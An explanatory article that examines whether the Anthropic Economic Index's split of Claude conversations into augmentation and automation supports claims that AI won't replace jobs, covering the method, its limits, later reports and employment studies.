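# Does the Anthropic Economic Index show that AI won't replace jobs?

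## What Anthropic counted in February 2025

The claim that AI won't replace jobs often rests on two figures from a large sample of conversations with the AI model Claude. 57% of the conversations looked like "augmentation", where the AI works with a person, and 43% looked like "automation", where the AI does the task for the person. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, published the figures on 10 February 2025 in the first release of the Anthropic Economic Index, its series of reports and datasets on what people use Claude for. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), who all worked at Anthropic, explained the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the research paper behind the announcement.

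Economists studying how language models would affect work had mostly forecast which tasks a model could perform, run experiments on particular tasks, or surveyed workers. Anthropic could instead look at what people typed to Claude.

### How the count worked

Handa and colleagues began with one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, by individuals on the Free plan or the paid Pro plan. The split comes from these conversations. Their abstract mentions more than four million conversations, but that total covers several analyses.

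Claude read the conversations through a tool called Clio, and the researchers saw only aggregated results. *Clio* (2024) describes using AI assistants to strip out personal details and setting minimum sizes for any group that appears in the output. Claude therefore classified its own use at every step that follows.

Anthropic first used a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to screen for conversations that could "possibly involve an occupational task", which is a broad criterion. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's societal impacts team, described the result more strongly in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), as a sample of conversations "actually about work". When Handa and colleagues checked the conversations that had passed the screen, about 23% were not work, and the other 77% included some that were only "possibly" work. Coursework made up 5 to 10%. Most of the non-work conversations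 still resembled some occupation's tasks, as planning one's own meals resembles a dietitian's work.

The researchers then matched conversations to jobs using O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks more than 900 occupations down into over 19,000 task statements. That list was too long to give Claude at once, so they had Claude arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the individual tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude started at the top and chose the best branch at each level until it reached a single task. If several occupations shared a task, each got an equal fraction of the conversation. To protect privacy, the researchers excluded tasks with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts.

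The augmentation and automation figures come from a separate question about the same week's conversations. The researchers asked Claude to identify the "primary collaboration pattern" in each one by looking at how the human structures requests and engages with the AI. Claude could choose one of five patterns or answer "None". If a conversation mixed patterns, Claude was told to choose the most frequent one.

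The words "automation" and "augmentation" don't appear in those instructions, and neither does the question of whether anyone would otherwise have paid a person for the task. The researchers sorted the five patterns into two groups themselves.

### The five patterns

The examples below are the paper's own, shortened. The shares come from the announcement.

| Pattern | What happens | Example | Share | Group |
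|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a whole task with minimal interaction | "Format this technical documentation in Markdown" | 27.8% | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user relays results from the outside world until the task is done | A user pastes a Python script that gives an error, then reports "a different error" | 14.8% | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude refine a piece of work together | A user drafts a marketing strategy with Claude, then asks for "some concrete metrics" | 31.3% | Augmentation |
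| Learning | The user wants an explanation | "Can you explain how neural networks work?" | 23.3% | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check the user's own work | A user has written a database query and wants the logic checked | 2.8% | Augmentation |

Directive and feedback loop add up to 42.6%, and task iteration, learning and validation add up to 57.4%. The often-quoted 43% and 57% are these totals rounded.

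The two figures, 57.4% and 42.6%, also add up to exactly 100%, which is a little odd because Claude had instructions to answer "None" "liberally". Anthropic probably dropped the "None" answers before calculating the percentages. In its January Index report, Anthropic (2026) gave the first sample's figures as 56% and 41%, and explained that some conversations match none of the five patterns. Reducing 57.4 and 42.6 by 3% gives 55.7 and 41.3, which round to 56 and 41, so the two versions are consistent. If so, Claude found a pattern in about 97% of conversations, despite a warning that it would be able to do so in only some of them.

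Directive conversations were mostly writing and other content generation, along with business emails and schoolwork such as geometry proofs. Feedback loops were almost entirely coding and debugging. Task iteration included web pages, résumés and cover letters. Learning included explanations of martial law and advice on digestive health. The few validation conversations were nearly all about translations.

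Handa and colleagues count feedback loops as automation because the user mostly carries error messages to Claude, which does the fixing. One could argue with this, since the user keeps coming back, which looks like collaboration. If feedback loops were counted as augmentation, the shares would be 72% augmentation and 28% automation.

*The AI Skills Shift* (2026), a paper on which skills language models make obsolete, counts feedback loops as augmentation and reports 78.7% augmentation from Index data. Regrouping may not account for all of the difference from Anthropic's figure, because the paper counts 3,364 task-level patterns, while Anthropic counted conversations. The paper also describes feedback loops as people refining the AI's output, which is how Anthropic defines task iteration. The headline share deserves some care, since reclassifying one category can move it by 15 points.

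### Two senses of the same words

Handa and colleagues take the distinction from the labour economist David Autor, and in economics it concerns the demand for workers. Technology substitutes for labour when a machine takes over tasks that people did. It complements labour when it makes the work people still do more valuable, so that employers want more workers. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that automation does both. It replaces people at particular tasks, as its builders usually intend, but it also raises output in ways that increase the demand for labour. Determining which effect is larger requires data on hiring and pay, which chat transcripts don't contain.

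Anthropic's label describes the style of a conversation, which doesn't determine whether a worker gains or loses paid work. Suppose someone asks Claude to explain a digestive complaint and then decides not to pay a dietitian. The conversation counts as learning, and therefore as augmentation, but a dietitian has lost a client. Now suppose a consultant tells Claude to format a report and uses the spare hour to take on more business. That conversation counts as directive, and therefore as automation, but the consultant has more paid work than before.

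Handa and colleagues acknowledge the first kind of case, noting that a nutrition question might come from a dietitian or a member of the public. They say wide access to such help could matter a great deal for the professions involved, but that measuring the effect was outside their study.

The label also doesn't reflect the size of a task. A conversation counts once whether Claude fixed a typo or drafted a business plan. Anthropic later gave the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated in the Index's sense although it leaves Claude very little to decide. In the second Index report, published in March 2025, Anthropic (2025) broke the patterns down by occupation. Translators' tasks were among the most directive, while those of copywriters and editors showed the most task iteration. Part of that difference surely arises because Claude can finish a translation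 in one reply, whereas users are likely to ask for another draft of advertising copy.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios on launch day that the distinctions between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" were "subtle and emerging right now".

### Checks and limits

To check Claude's labels, the researchers reviewed 150 conversations by hand and judged that Claude had chosen the best of the five patterns in 90.7% of them. They found 86% of its matches to individual occupational tasks acceptable, with thousands of tasks to choose from.

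These scores are decent, but privacy rules let staff read only conversations on which users had submitted feedback, and Handa and colleagues accept that these probably differ from ordinary ones. The raters also checked labels Claude had already assigned, which is an easier test to pass than agreement between people who label conversations without seeing each other's answers.

An error rate of around 9% matters when the result is this close to even. Many errors wouldn't affect the split, since confusing learning with task iteration leaves a conversation in the same group. Nothing suggests that the errors all ran one way, but if every one were an automated conversation that Claude had labelled as augmented, the augmentation share would fall from 57% to about 48%.

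The measured share of automation also depends on which model classifies the conversations. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had two versions of Claude classify the same later sample and got 45% automation from one and 49% from the other.

Handa and colleagues excluded all business customers from the sample, meaning the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who uses the API, through which a company's own software calls Claude directly. That was reasonable because they wanted to study individual use, but it leaves a large gap in the evidence about replacement. A firm that wanted software to do some of its employees' work would be more likely to build on the API than to have someone type into a chat box.

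The individuals were not typical workers either. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37.2% of conversations, while those occupations employ 3.4% of US workers. Anthropic noted that it markets Claude for coding and declined to call the sample representative of AI use in general.

The last limit is that the data cover only the conversation itself. Anthropic could not tell whether users then pasted the answer straight into a document, checked it against other sources, rewrote it or threw it away. A request for a complete memo counts as automation, but the user may then edit the memo, which would be augmentation. Handa and colleagues say the true augmentation share "may be even higher" for this reason.

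That is fair, but the same gap in the data also leaves out cases that point the other way, such as a manager who revises a marketing plan with Claude five times and then stops using a marketing agency. The announcement does not discuss such cases.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic called the result a "slight lean towards augmentation" and, in the paper's conclusion, described usage as splitting "nearly evenly". Neither document contains a prediction that jobs are safe, although some readers read them that way.

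Anthropic did go further than the data in one sentence of the announcement, writing that in just over half of cases "AI was not being used to replace people ...". The labels show that in just over half of the labelled conversations the user went back and forth with Claude, asked for an explanation or wanted something checked. They did not record whether any of this replaced a person.

Anthropic also reported no evidence in the dataset of jobs being entirely automated. This came from a different measurement, which people often run together with the split: how many of an occupation's tasks showed up in the conversations at all. About 4% of occupations had some Claude use in at least three-quarters of their tasks. About 11% had it in at least half, and about 36% in at least a quarter. Physical therapists sat at the quarter mark, with conversations that matched research and patient education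 but none that matched hands-on treatment. (By coincidence there is another 57% here, the share of occupations with use in at least a tenth of their tasks. It has nothing to do with augmentation.)

Depth of use is independent of the split between automation and augmentation. People in an occupation could use Claude for only a tenth of their tasks and delegate those completely, or use it for nearly all of them without delegating any. The threshold for counting a task as one where people use AI was also low: 15 conversations from five accounts, out of a million. The small share of occupations with deep use is therefore stronger evidence that such use was rare, at least among chat users in December 2024. The low threshold does not make up for the lack of data on business customers.

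The remark about the future of jobs also depends on the depth of AI use, not on the 57% figure. If AI use stays confined to certain tasks, and only a few jobs use it for the vast majority of their tasks, Anthropic thought the future "might be one where most current jobs evolve rather than disappear". If use instead keeps spreading across tasks with no sign of levelling off, Handa and colleagues wrote, a more comprehensive change in the workplace becomes possible.

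## The claim that the split shows jobs are safe, and the objections to it

Some journalists included the condition in Anthropic's remark about the future of jobs, and others drew a conclusion about employment directly from the 57% figure.

### How a usage figure became a claim about jobs

On launch day, Axios quoted Anthropic's sentence giving the two shares. HR Dive, a human resources trade publication, also reported the shares, quoted the condition in full and included Anthropic's warning that some users might be pursuing a hobby. It added only that the findings "may be reassuring to workers fearful that AI could replace them".

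Other trade outlets were less careful and made claims that Claude's labels could not support. AIwire's *Where Is AI Making the Greatest Impact in the Workforce?* (18 February 2025) said that AI was "augmenting workflows rather than eliminating jobs". Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic's New "Economic Index" Reveals Who's Really Using AI for Work* said that AI was boosting many people's productivity "rather than outright replacing workers", though it also quoted the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, who doubted that Claude was very popular with the general public.

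The same reading was still around a year later. *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (Axios, 15 January 2026) covered an Index report in which augmentation on Claude.ai had slipped to 52%. The article opened by claiming that AI was mostly helping people "instead of putting people out of work", and added that "AI is reshaping how people work, not if people work". The 52% figure is weak support for such broad claims. On the same day, Goldman (2026) concluded more modestly in Fortune's AI newsletter that the fate of jobs was more complicated than a simple story of replacement.

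Axios also reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, told Axios that "the future is uncertain".

Amodei gave that warning in May 2025, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar...* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic had published the 57% figure in a paper that lists him as an author, so he evidently didn't find it reassuring. Both could be right, since the figure describes a week of chats in December 2024 and the warning is a forecast.

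### How much the grouping matters

*The AI Skills Shift*, an academic paper by Rudra Jadhav and Janhavi Danve, draws the same conclusion from its own, larger augmentation share of 78.7%, which it argues challenges the common story of AI as a "job killer". The paper also says Anthropic showed that augmentation outweighs automation by roughly four to one, but the ratio in Handa and colleagues' figures is closer to four to three.

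Much of the 78.7% comes from feedback loops, which Anthropic treats as automation. They make up 32.5% of the patterns Jadhav and Danve counted. Adding them to the 21.3% that are directive raises automation's share to 53.8%, a majority.

Their choice is defensible. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin went through the five patterns in "Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index", an episode of their podcast *Justified Posteriors*. Fradkin said that task iteration "seems a lot like a feedback loop to me".

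Counting learning as augmentation is equally questionable. Someone who asks how neural networks work may be a student with no paid task for Claude to automate or augment. Excluding learning from the February 2025 figures takes 23.3 points off augmentation, leaving 34.1 points of augmentation and 42.6 of automation, or about 44% and 56% of the new total.

People who accept all of Claude's labels can therefore report augmentation at 44%, at 57% or, if they count feedback loops as augmentation instead of automation, at 72%. The differences between these figures don't reflect any hiring or firing.

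### The best case for reassurance

The better argument for optimism about jobs starts from the poor record of forecasts, and it doesn't require augmentation to be above 50%. In March 2026 Anthropic cited a prominent attempt to identify which US jobs companies could move offshore. That study classified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

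Forecasts about language models may also prove too high. Handa and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 prediction by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. They found use at that level in 57% of occupations, and did not find the heavy use in healthcare that Eloundou's team had predicted. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of workers and the second a share of occupations, and because the forecast was about what AI could affect, not what it already had.

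Still, data on actual use reflect the reasons people don't use a tool that would work, which forecasts of capability leave out. Fradkin thinks AI suits office and administrative work well, and was struck that such tasks made up only 8% of conversations when about 12% of US workers hold such jobs. He mentioned the hospital where his mother works, which restricts what staff may do with language models.

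Claude was also used for only a limited share of the tasks in most occupations, which left people plenty of others to do. McCrory made the point more broadly in an essay on X in July 2026. According to Lichtenberg, he wrote that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET.

This is the strongest part of the case, but it has two weaknesses. First, Axios reported that the share of jobs in which AI was used for at least a quarter of tasks had risen from 36% in early 2025 to 49%, and Handa and colleagues had said that growing breadth could be a sign of more comprehensive change. Second, an employer can cut jobs without automating any of them completely. If AI takes over 30% of the work of ten people, seven people can do the rest.

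McCrory also points to what users contribute. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes him as writing that people with more domain expertise succeed at their tasks more often and recover more consistently when Claude makes an error. After six months of use, they are also more likely to treat Claude as a "thought partner". If AI were good enough on its own, he argues, experience wouldn't make that difference. He had told Axios in January that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human direction more valuable.

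All this is decent evidence that a skilled person with Claude does better than Claude alone, but it doesn't show how many skilled people employers will want. McCrory bases his claim that AI has not materially raised unemployment on government labour statistics rather than on the split, and he concedes that hiring of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI has weakened.

### The economists' objection

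Benzell, who has studied automation for more than a decade, was happy to see conversations sorted by style, but on Justified Posteriors he objected "deeply" to calling one group automation and the other augmentation. He thinks "automation" should mean a technology that reduces demand for labour.

His example was Eli Whitney's cotton gin. The machine took over nearly all the labour of removing seeds from harvested cotton, which makes it look like a clear case of automation. It also allowed American cotton to outcompete European wool and linen, and the demand for enslaved workers in the American South exploded. If the gin automated anyone's job, Benzell said, it was the sheep herders'. (The example is also a reminder that rising demand for labour need not be good for the people who do the work.)

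Fradkin defended the word "automation" for whole occupations. If a machine takes over every task in someone's occupation, that person may find other work but won't necessarily benefit from new demand elsewhere. He was less happy with the labels on single conversations. For example, the Index counts a user who asks Claude to format technical documentation as automating a task, but that user presumably wrote the documentation. Benzell suggested reading the 57% as the share of conversations in which users bring more of their own thinking, but Fradkin wasn't sure he liked that reading either.

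Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Working with AI*, using data much like Anthropic's. They analysed 200,000 conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Instead of giving each conversation one label, they recorded separately what the user was trying to do and what the AI did to help. In 40% of conversations, the two had no work activity in common. For instance, a person who asks for a recipe is trying to cook, while the AI provides information. A single label would leave out either the activity the AI assists or the one it performs.

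Tomlinson and colleagues then warned that it "would be a mistake" to expect job or wage losses where AI performs the work and rising wages where it assists, because the outcome depends on business decisions that are hard to predict. They point to cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. The number of teller jobs rose, because banks could open more branches at lower cost and tellers could concentrate on customer relationships. In *Applicability vs. job displacement*, a follow-up note about the public interest in this research, Microsoft added that the method was unlikely to lead to firm conclusions about displacement.

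### Productivity and demand

A simple model shows what decides the outcome in cases like these. Employment in an industry equals the amount it sells divided by the amount each worker produces. Suppose AI multiplies output per worker by g, and competition pushes the price down in line, to 1/g of its old level. How much more customers buy then depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. If e is constant, sales grow by the factor g^e. Each worker now produces g times as much, so employment changes by the factor

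g^e ÷ g = g^(e−1)

A hypothetical industry has 100 workers who use AI only to augment their work. They talk through drafts with it and have it check their work, and each of them gets 40% more done, so g is 1.4. The table shows how many workers the industry then needs, both in this case and in a more extreme one where each worker produces ten times as much.

| Price elasticity (e) | Rise in sales, g = 1.4 | Workers needed, g = 1.4 | Workers needed, g = 10 |
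|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 85 | 32 |
| 1 | 40% | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 66% | 118 | 316 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, about 15 people lose their jobs in an industry where AI did nothing except collaborate.

Now suppose AI takes over two-sevenths of the work completely. Workers delegate each of these tasks with a single instruction and spend the time they save on the other five-sevenths. Each worker again produces 1.4 times as much, so the industry still needs 85, 100 or 118 workers, even though every conversation would now count as directive, because the formula doesn't include the style of the conversation. The 43% is therefore no more evidence that jobs will disappear than the 57% is that they are safe, since an industry can be hiring while its workers delegate tasks to AI all day.

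Amodei relied on this kind of reasoning in May 2026, when he sounded more optimistic. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg links the remark to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. In the model, total use of labour increases only when the elasticity, e, is above 1. All 100 workers keep their jobs only if customers want ten times as much of what they make. If e is 0.5, only 32 workers stay.

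Lichtenberg adds that markets and workers need time to adjust, but Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. By June he was again warning of lasting job losses and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

The model is crude. If firms keep the savings as profit and don't cut prices, sales stay flat and 71 workers can do the work of 100, however elastic demand is. The model also ignores jobs that appear elsewhere when customers spend the money they save. It stops working once AI can do the entire job, because extra demand then creates no work for people in that occupation. How much of each job AI can do therefore matters much more than whether users talk with it as it works.

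People can be optimistic about AI's effect on workers even if they expect it to displace many jobs. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) opens with the technology company Block, which announced that it was cutting its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people. The essay still argues that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers, provided AI vastly outperforms them. This argument does not depend on a high augmentation share.

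### Workers who leave no conversation

Even with perfect labels, the sample would leave out the people who matter most to the question, such as employees a company has laid off and graduates it decided not to hire. A conversation enters the sample only when someone types to Claude, so the sample consists of people who are still doing the task in some form.

Suppose a marketing agency has ten copywriters who all refine their drafts with Claude. The agency finds that four of them can now serve all its clients, so it lays off the other six. The remaining four still refine their drafts with Claude, so every conversation counts as task iteration both before and after the layoffs. The agency's augmentation share stays at 100% even though it has cut 60% of its copywriters.

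The same gap can also hide job gains. If cheaper advertising copy brings a small shop enough customers to hire another sales assistant, that assistant may never use Claude, and the Index would then miss the new job.

McCrory's evidence about experienced users may have a related problem, because people with six months of use are the ones who stayed. Others may have stopped because they found Claude useless or lost the job they were using it for. Unless the analysis follows the same people over time, some of the difference between experienced users and newcomers could come from who dropped out.

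Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June report that it had "previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions". It reported the first findings from a survey, launched that April, of how people think AI is changing their work and their opportunities. The survey can record what happens after a chat ends, but it may still miss the six copywriters if it reaches only people who use Claude.

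## Whether augmentation stayed ahead in later reports

Automation gained on augmentation on Claude.ai, overtook it in August 2025 and then fell back. By February 2026 augmentation led by 9 points, compared with 15 in the first sample.

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 56% (first published as 57%) | 41% (first published as 43%) |
| February–March 2025 | 57% | about 43% |
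| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

The restated figures for the first sample apparently count conversations that fit no pattern. In the March 2025 report, Anthropic gave only the 57%, and the 43% is the remainder, so that row probably leaves those conversations out. Counting them would make the figures about 55% and 42%. The February 2026 figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the Index report published in March 2026.

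Most of the change came from directive conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task. Their share rose from 27% in the first sample to 39% in August 2025, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have drawn people back towards collaborating with Claude. This shift back appeared across many kinds of occupation and came mainly from users refining a piece of work with Claude.

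In January 2026, Anthropic thought that "the underlying trend is still toward greater automation" but that the August spike had overstated its speed. That was a fair reading of automation's shares up to then, which were 41%, 49% and 45%. February's 44% makes it a little less convincing, since automation had risen only 3 points in 14 months by then.

### The classifier changed as well

Anthropic kept changing the model that labels the conversations. It replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet for the early 2025 sample, then used Sonnet 4 for the August sample and Sonnet 4.5 for the November one. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%.

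The crossover may disappear with that change. Automation at 45% would lead only if augmentation were below 45%, which would leave more than 10% of conversations with no pattern. That share was 3.9% with Sonnet 4. If it was similar with Sonnet 3.7, augmentation would still have led by about 51% to 45%.

Automation still rises when the same model labels both samples, but by less. Sonnet 3.7 labelled 42% or 43% of the early 2025 sample as automation, and the share was 2 or 3 points higher by August. The published series shows a rise of 8 points between December 2024 and August 2025. Appel and colleagues checked that the growth in directive use wasn't just a change in what people used Claude for, and they found it in a wide range of occupations.

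The fall in November calls for the same caution, because Anthropic had switched the model that applies the labels to Sonnet 4.5. It mentioned the switch in a footnote and called the effects of such changes "modest", but the one effect it had measured, 4 points, is as large as the whole drop in automation between August and November. Part of the spike could be due to Sonnet 4 applying the automation labels more freely than the models before and after it.

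The line between automation and augmentation may also have moved. In June 2026, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, was a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The original paper counted asking for changes to a draft as task iteration, which is a form of augmentation. One example doesn't prove that the labels changed, but shifts of a few percentage points between reports are too small to be strong evidence of a change in how people use Claude.

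### Traffic from businesses

Appel and colleagues added traffic from the API, which the first Index report had left out, and found that 77% of API transcripts in August 2025 showed automation and 12% showed augmentation. Automation was the more common pattern in 97% of tasks on the API, compared with 47% on Claude.ai. The researchers expected automation built into companies' systems to bring larger productivity gains and bigger changes in the labour market than individual use.

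The November 2025 sample was similar. Anthropic classified about three-quarters of API records as automation and 64% as directive, twice the directive share on Claude.ai. About 74% of API use was for work, compared with 46% on Claude.ai. Office and administrative tasks, including drafting sales emails, sorting messages, processing invoices and booking appointments, made up 13% of API traffic, up 3 percentage points since August. Companies pay people to do these tasks, so this use is better evidence about replacement than a student's chat about geometry.

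Even so, the API figures probably understate how much people are involved. Anthropic sees each request on its own and can't link it to earlier ones. If a writer revises a speech ten times in an app built on Claude, the revisions could appear as ten separate requests, each looking like a task handed over with no discussion. Automation also doesn't guarantee a usable result. Claude rated 49% of API tasks as successful, compared with 67% in chat, although some of that gap may reflect the missing context.

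Anthropic then wrote in its March report that API automation had "decreased sharply" in February 2026 (the chart is in an appendix) and that augmentation had increased slightly. If so, the share of requests that fit neither group must have grown. It was already about 11% in August 2025.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may explain much of this. By then it made up a large share of the sampled API traffic, and it splits a coding job into smaller calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks. A developer might give one instruction, and Claude Code would then send separate requests to read files, search for a function and run a test. A classifier given only one of those requests may find no sign of a user handing over a task or collaborating on it, and could reasonably label it "None".

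Anthropic uses the point about small calls to explain why API use is spread over more tasks, not to explain the fall in automation. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified but gives no evidence. That explanation still seems more likely than businesses putting people back in charge of each step. In the same period, two kinds of automated work, sales outreach and the monitoring of markets and trades, each at least doubled their share of API traffic.

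Averaging the chat and API shares won't give a figure for all use of Claude, because Anthropic samples a million records from each, regardless of how much traffic each carries. The units also differ, since a record is a whole conversation in chat but a single request on the API.

### Work that leaves the chat window

Another problem with the chat figure is that people have been moving work out of chat. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API. Anthropic thinks this migration may signal "more imminent transformation of work" in the jobs involved.

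Suppose people bring 100 tasks to chat and automate 50 of them. If 30 of the automated tasks move to another product, 20 of the 70 tasks left in chat are automated, or 29%. The augmented share of chat rises from 50% to 71%, although people are delegating as much as before.

Moving to a new product can also change how people do a task. The table also includes two cases in which people automate everything they move there.

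| The 30 tasks that leave chat | Automated share of remaining chat | Automated tasks out of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 automated tasks | 29% | 50 |
| 15 automated and 15 augmented tasks, all automated after the move | 50% | 65 |
| 30 augmented tasks, all automated after the move | 71% | 80 |

The chat figure can therefore fall, stay level or rise, but it doesn't match the total in any of these cases. Anthropic describes coding as moving "from augmentative usage in Claude.ai to more automated workflows", which would raise the automated share of the remaining chats. In early 2025, however, computer and mathematical tasks in chat split about evenly between automation and augmentation. If a tenth of all chats moved out of Claude.ai and half of those were automated, an automation share of 43% would fall only to about 42%.

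Migration may therefore explain little of the fall in chat automation after August 2025. The bigger concern is that total delegation could have risen a lot while the chat figure hardly changed.

By June 2026 Anthropic had accepted that "chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI". The report it published that month groups chat with Cowork, a product that lets people who aren't developers use Claude Code's ability to work on files. Its main text gives no overall split between augmentation and automation. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's home page for the Index still showed 26 June as its last update, so the February shares appear to be the latest.

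The June report shows that the way people work with Claude depends heavily on the product. When people produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, but in the Index's terms the chat and Cowork conversations look like task iteration, while the Claude Code sessions look directive.

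Anthropic also scored how many decisions users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5, separately from the automation label. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more on the same tasks, and the rest because they used the two groups of products to make different things.

Claude Code sessions more often use Opus, a more capable class of Claude model, but that doesn't explain the gap. Among sessions that used the less capable Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. People apparently delegate more because the product makes it easy, and chat data alone wouldn't show that.

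A single prompt can still contain plenty of human judgement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This is more reassuring for people who decide what to build than for people who build what others have decided on.

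### Experienced users and high-adoption countries

People also seem to delegate less as they get used to Claude. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, 29.4% of conversations were directive among people who had signed up at least six months earlier, compared with 38.1% among newer users. The experienced users more often iterated, learned and checked their own work.

In the table that Business Data Solutions reproduces, the five patterns add up to 58.5% augmentation and 41.5% automation for experienced users, and to 50.2% and 49.8% for newer users. Nearly all of augmentation's lead in chat therefore came from people who had been using Claude for at least six months.

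In *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job*, Urwin (2026) concluded that the immediate future of AI points to augmented intelligence rather than full automation. This goes too far, because the comparison between experienced and newer users leaves out people who had stopped using Claude. The experienced users also brought different tasks, with 48.9% of their conversations for work compared with 41.6% for newer users. Anthropic adjusted for task when it compared the two groups' success rates, but it did not adjust the delegation figures.

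Experience in chat may not predict how people behave with agents either. In the Claude Code study, Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject they were working on. Subject expertise isn't the same as time spent with Claude, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that a skilled person may discuss a draft at length in chat but hand over large pieces of work in Claude Code.

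A change in the mix of users can also shift the split, even if nobody changes their habits. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought many first-time users to Claude around the time of the February sample. If newer users' share of conversations rose from 40% to 60%, automation would go up by about 1.7 points, which is more than the actual change between November and February.

Countries show a similar pattern. Appel and colleagues measured adoption with an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Countries with high adoption tend to use Claude for a wider range of tasks, so the researchers adjusted for the amount of automation that each country's mix of tasks would predict. After this adjustment, each additional point on the index was associated with about 3 percentage points less automation, and adoption accounted for about 39%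 of the remaining variation in automation between countries.

Appel and colleagues found this somewhat counter-intuitive and could only speculate about the cause, mentioning culture, economic conditions and the possibility that early adopters in each country prefer to delegate. The figures for experienced users are evidence against the last explanation, at least for Claude users as a whole.

Better-paid work seems to involve more discussion too. Anthropic's June report sorted work conversations in chat and Cowork by the typical wage of the matching occupation. In the top third, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in the bottom third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much in each turn. Anthropic thought this looked "more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing". The difference may also mean that better-paid tasks are bigger.

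The findings on experience also help explain why directive use rose in 2025. Appel and colleagues considered two main explanations. Better models may have been able to complete more tasks, which would put the people doing those tasks at greater risk of displacement. Or users may have been learning how to delegate, in which case the workers who adapted best could see more demand for their skills and higher wages.

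The idea that users were learning to delegate now looks weaker, because the experienced users in the February 2026 sample delegated less. Anthropic acknowledged that this "pushes back against a hypothesis we made last year". The finding that experienced users collaborate more is usually taken as good news for workers, but it also weakens the more hopeful explanation for the rise in delegation. Better models remain a plausible cause, and the August 2025 coding data are consistent with it. The share of tasks that involved creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, as expected if Claude's programs worked on the first attempt more often.

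## What employment studies find

Claude's labels become more useful when economists combine them with employment records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with US payroll data. The three Stanford researchers first released the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026.

### Payroll records and Claude's labels

The records come from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They used ratings by Eloundou's team to sort occupations into five groups by how much language models could affect each occupation's tasks.

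They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left the exposed occupations 19% behind the others (89 workers versus 110 for every 100 at the start). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, and young workers became less likely to leave those jobs.

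The researchers then used the Index to find, for each occupation, the amount of Claude use, the share of it that was automation and the share that was augmentation. These two shares needn't add up to 100%, so a regression can estimate a separate association for each.

For each share, the table gives the percentage-point difference in employment growth associated with an occupation's share being one standard deviation higher. Bold figures differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

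| Age | Automation, March 2025 labels | Augmentation, March 2025 labels | Automation, later labels | Augmentation, later labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | **−9.8** | +1.6 | **−8.4** | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | **−3.6** | +1.0 | **−4.1** | −0.2 |
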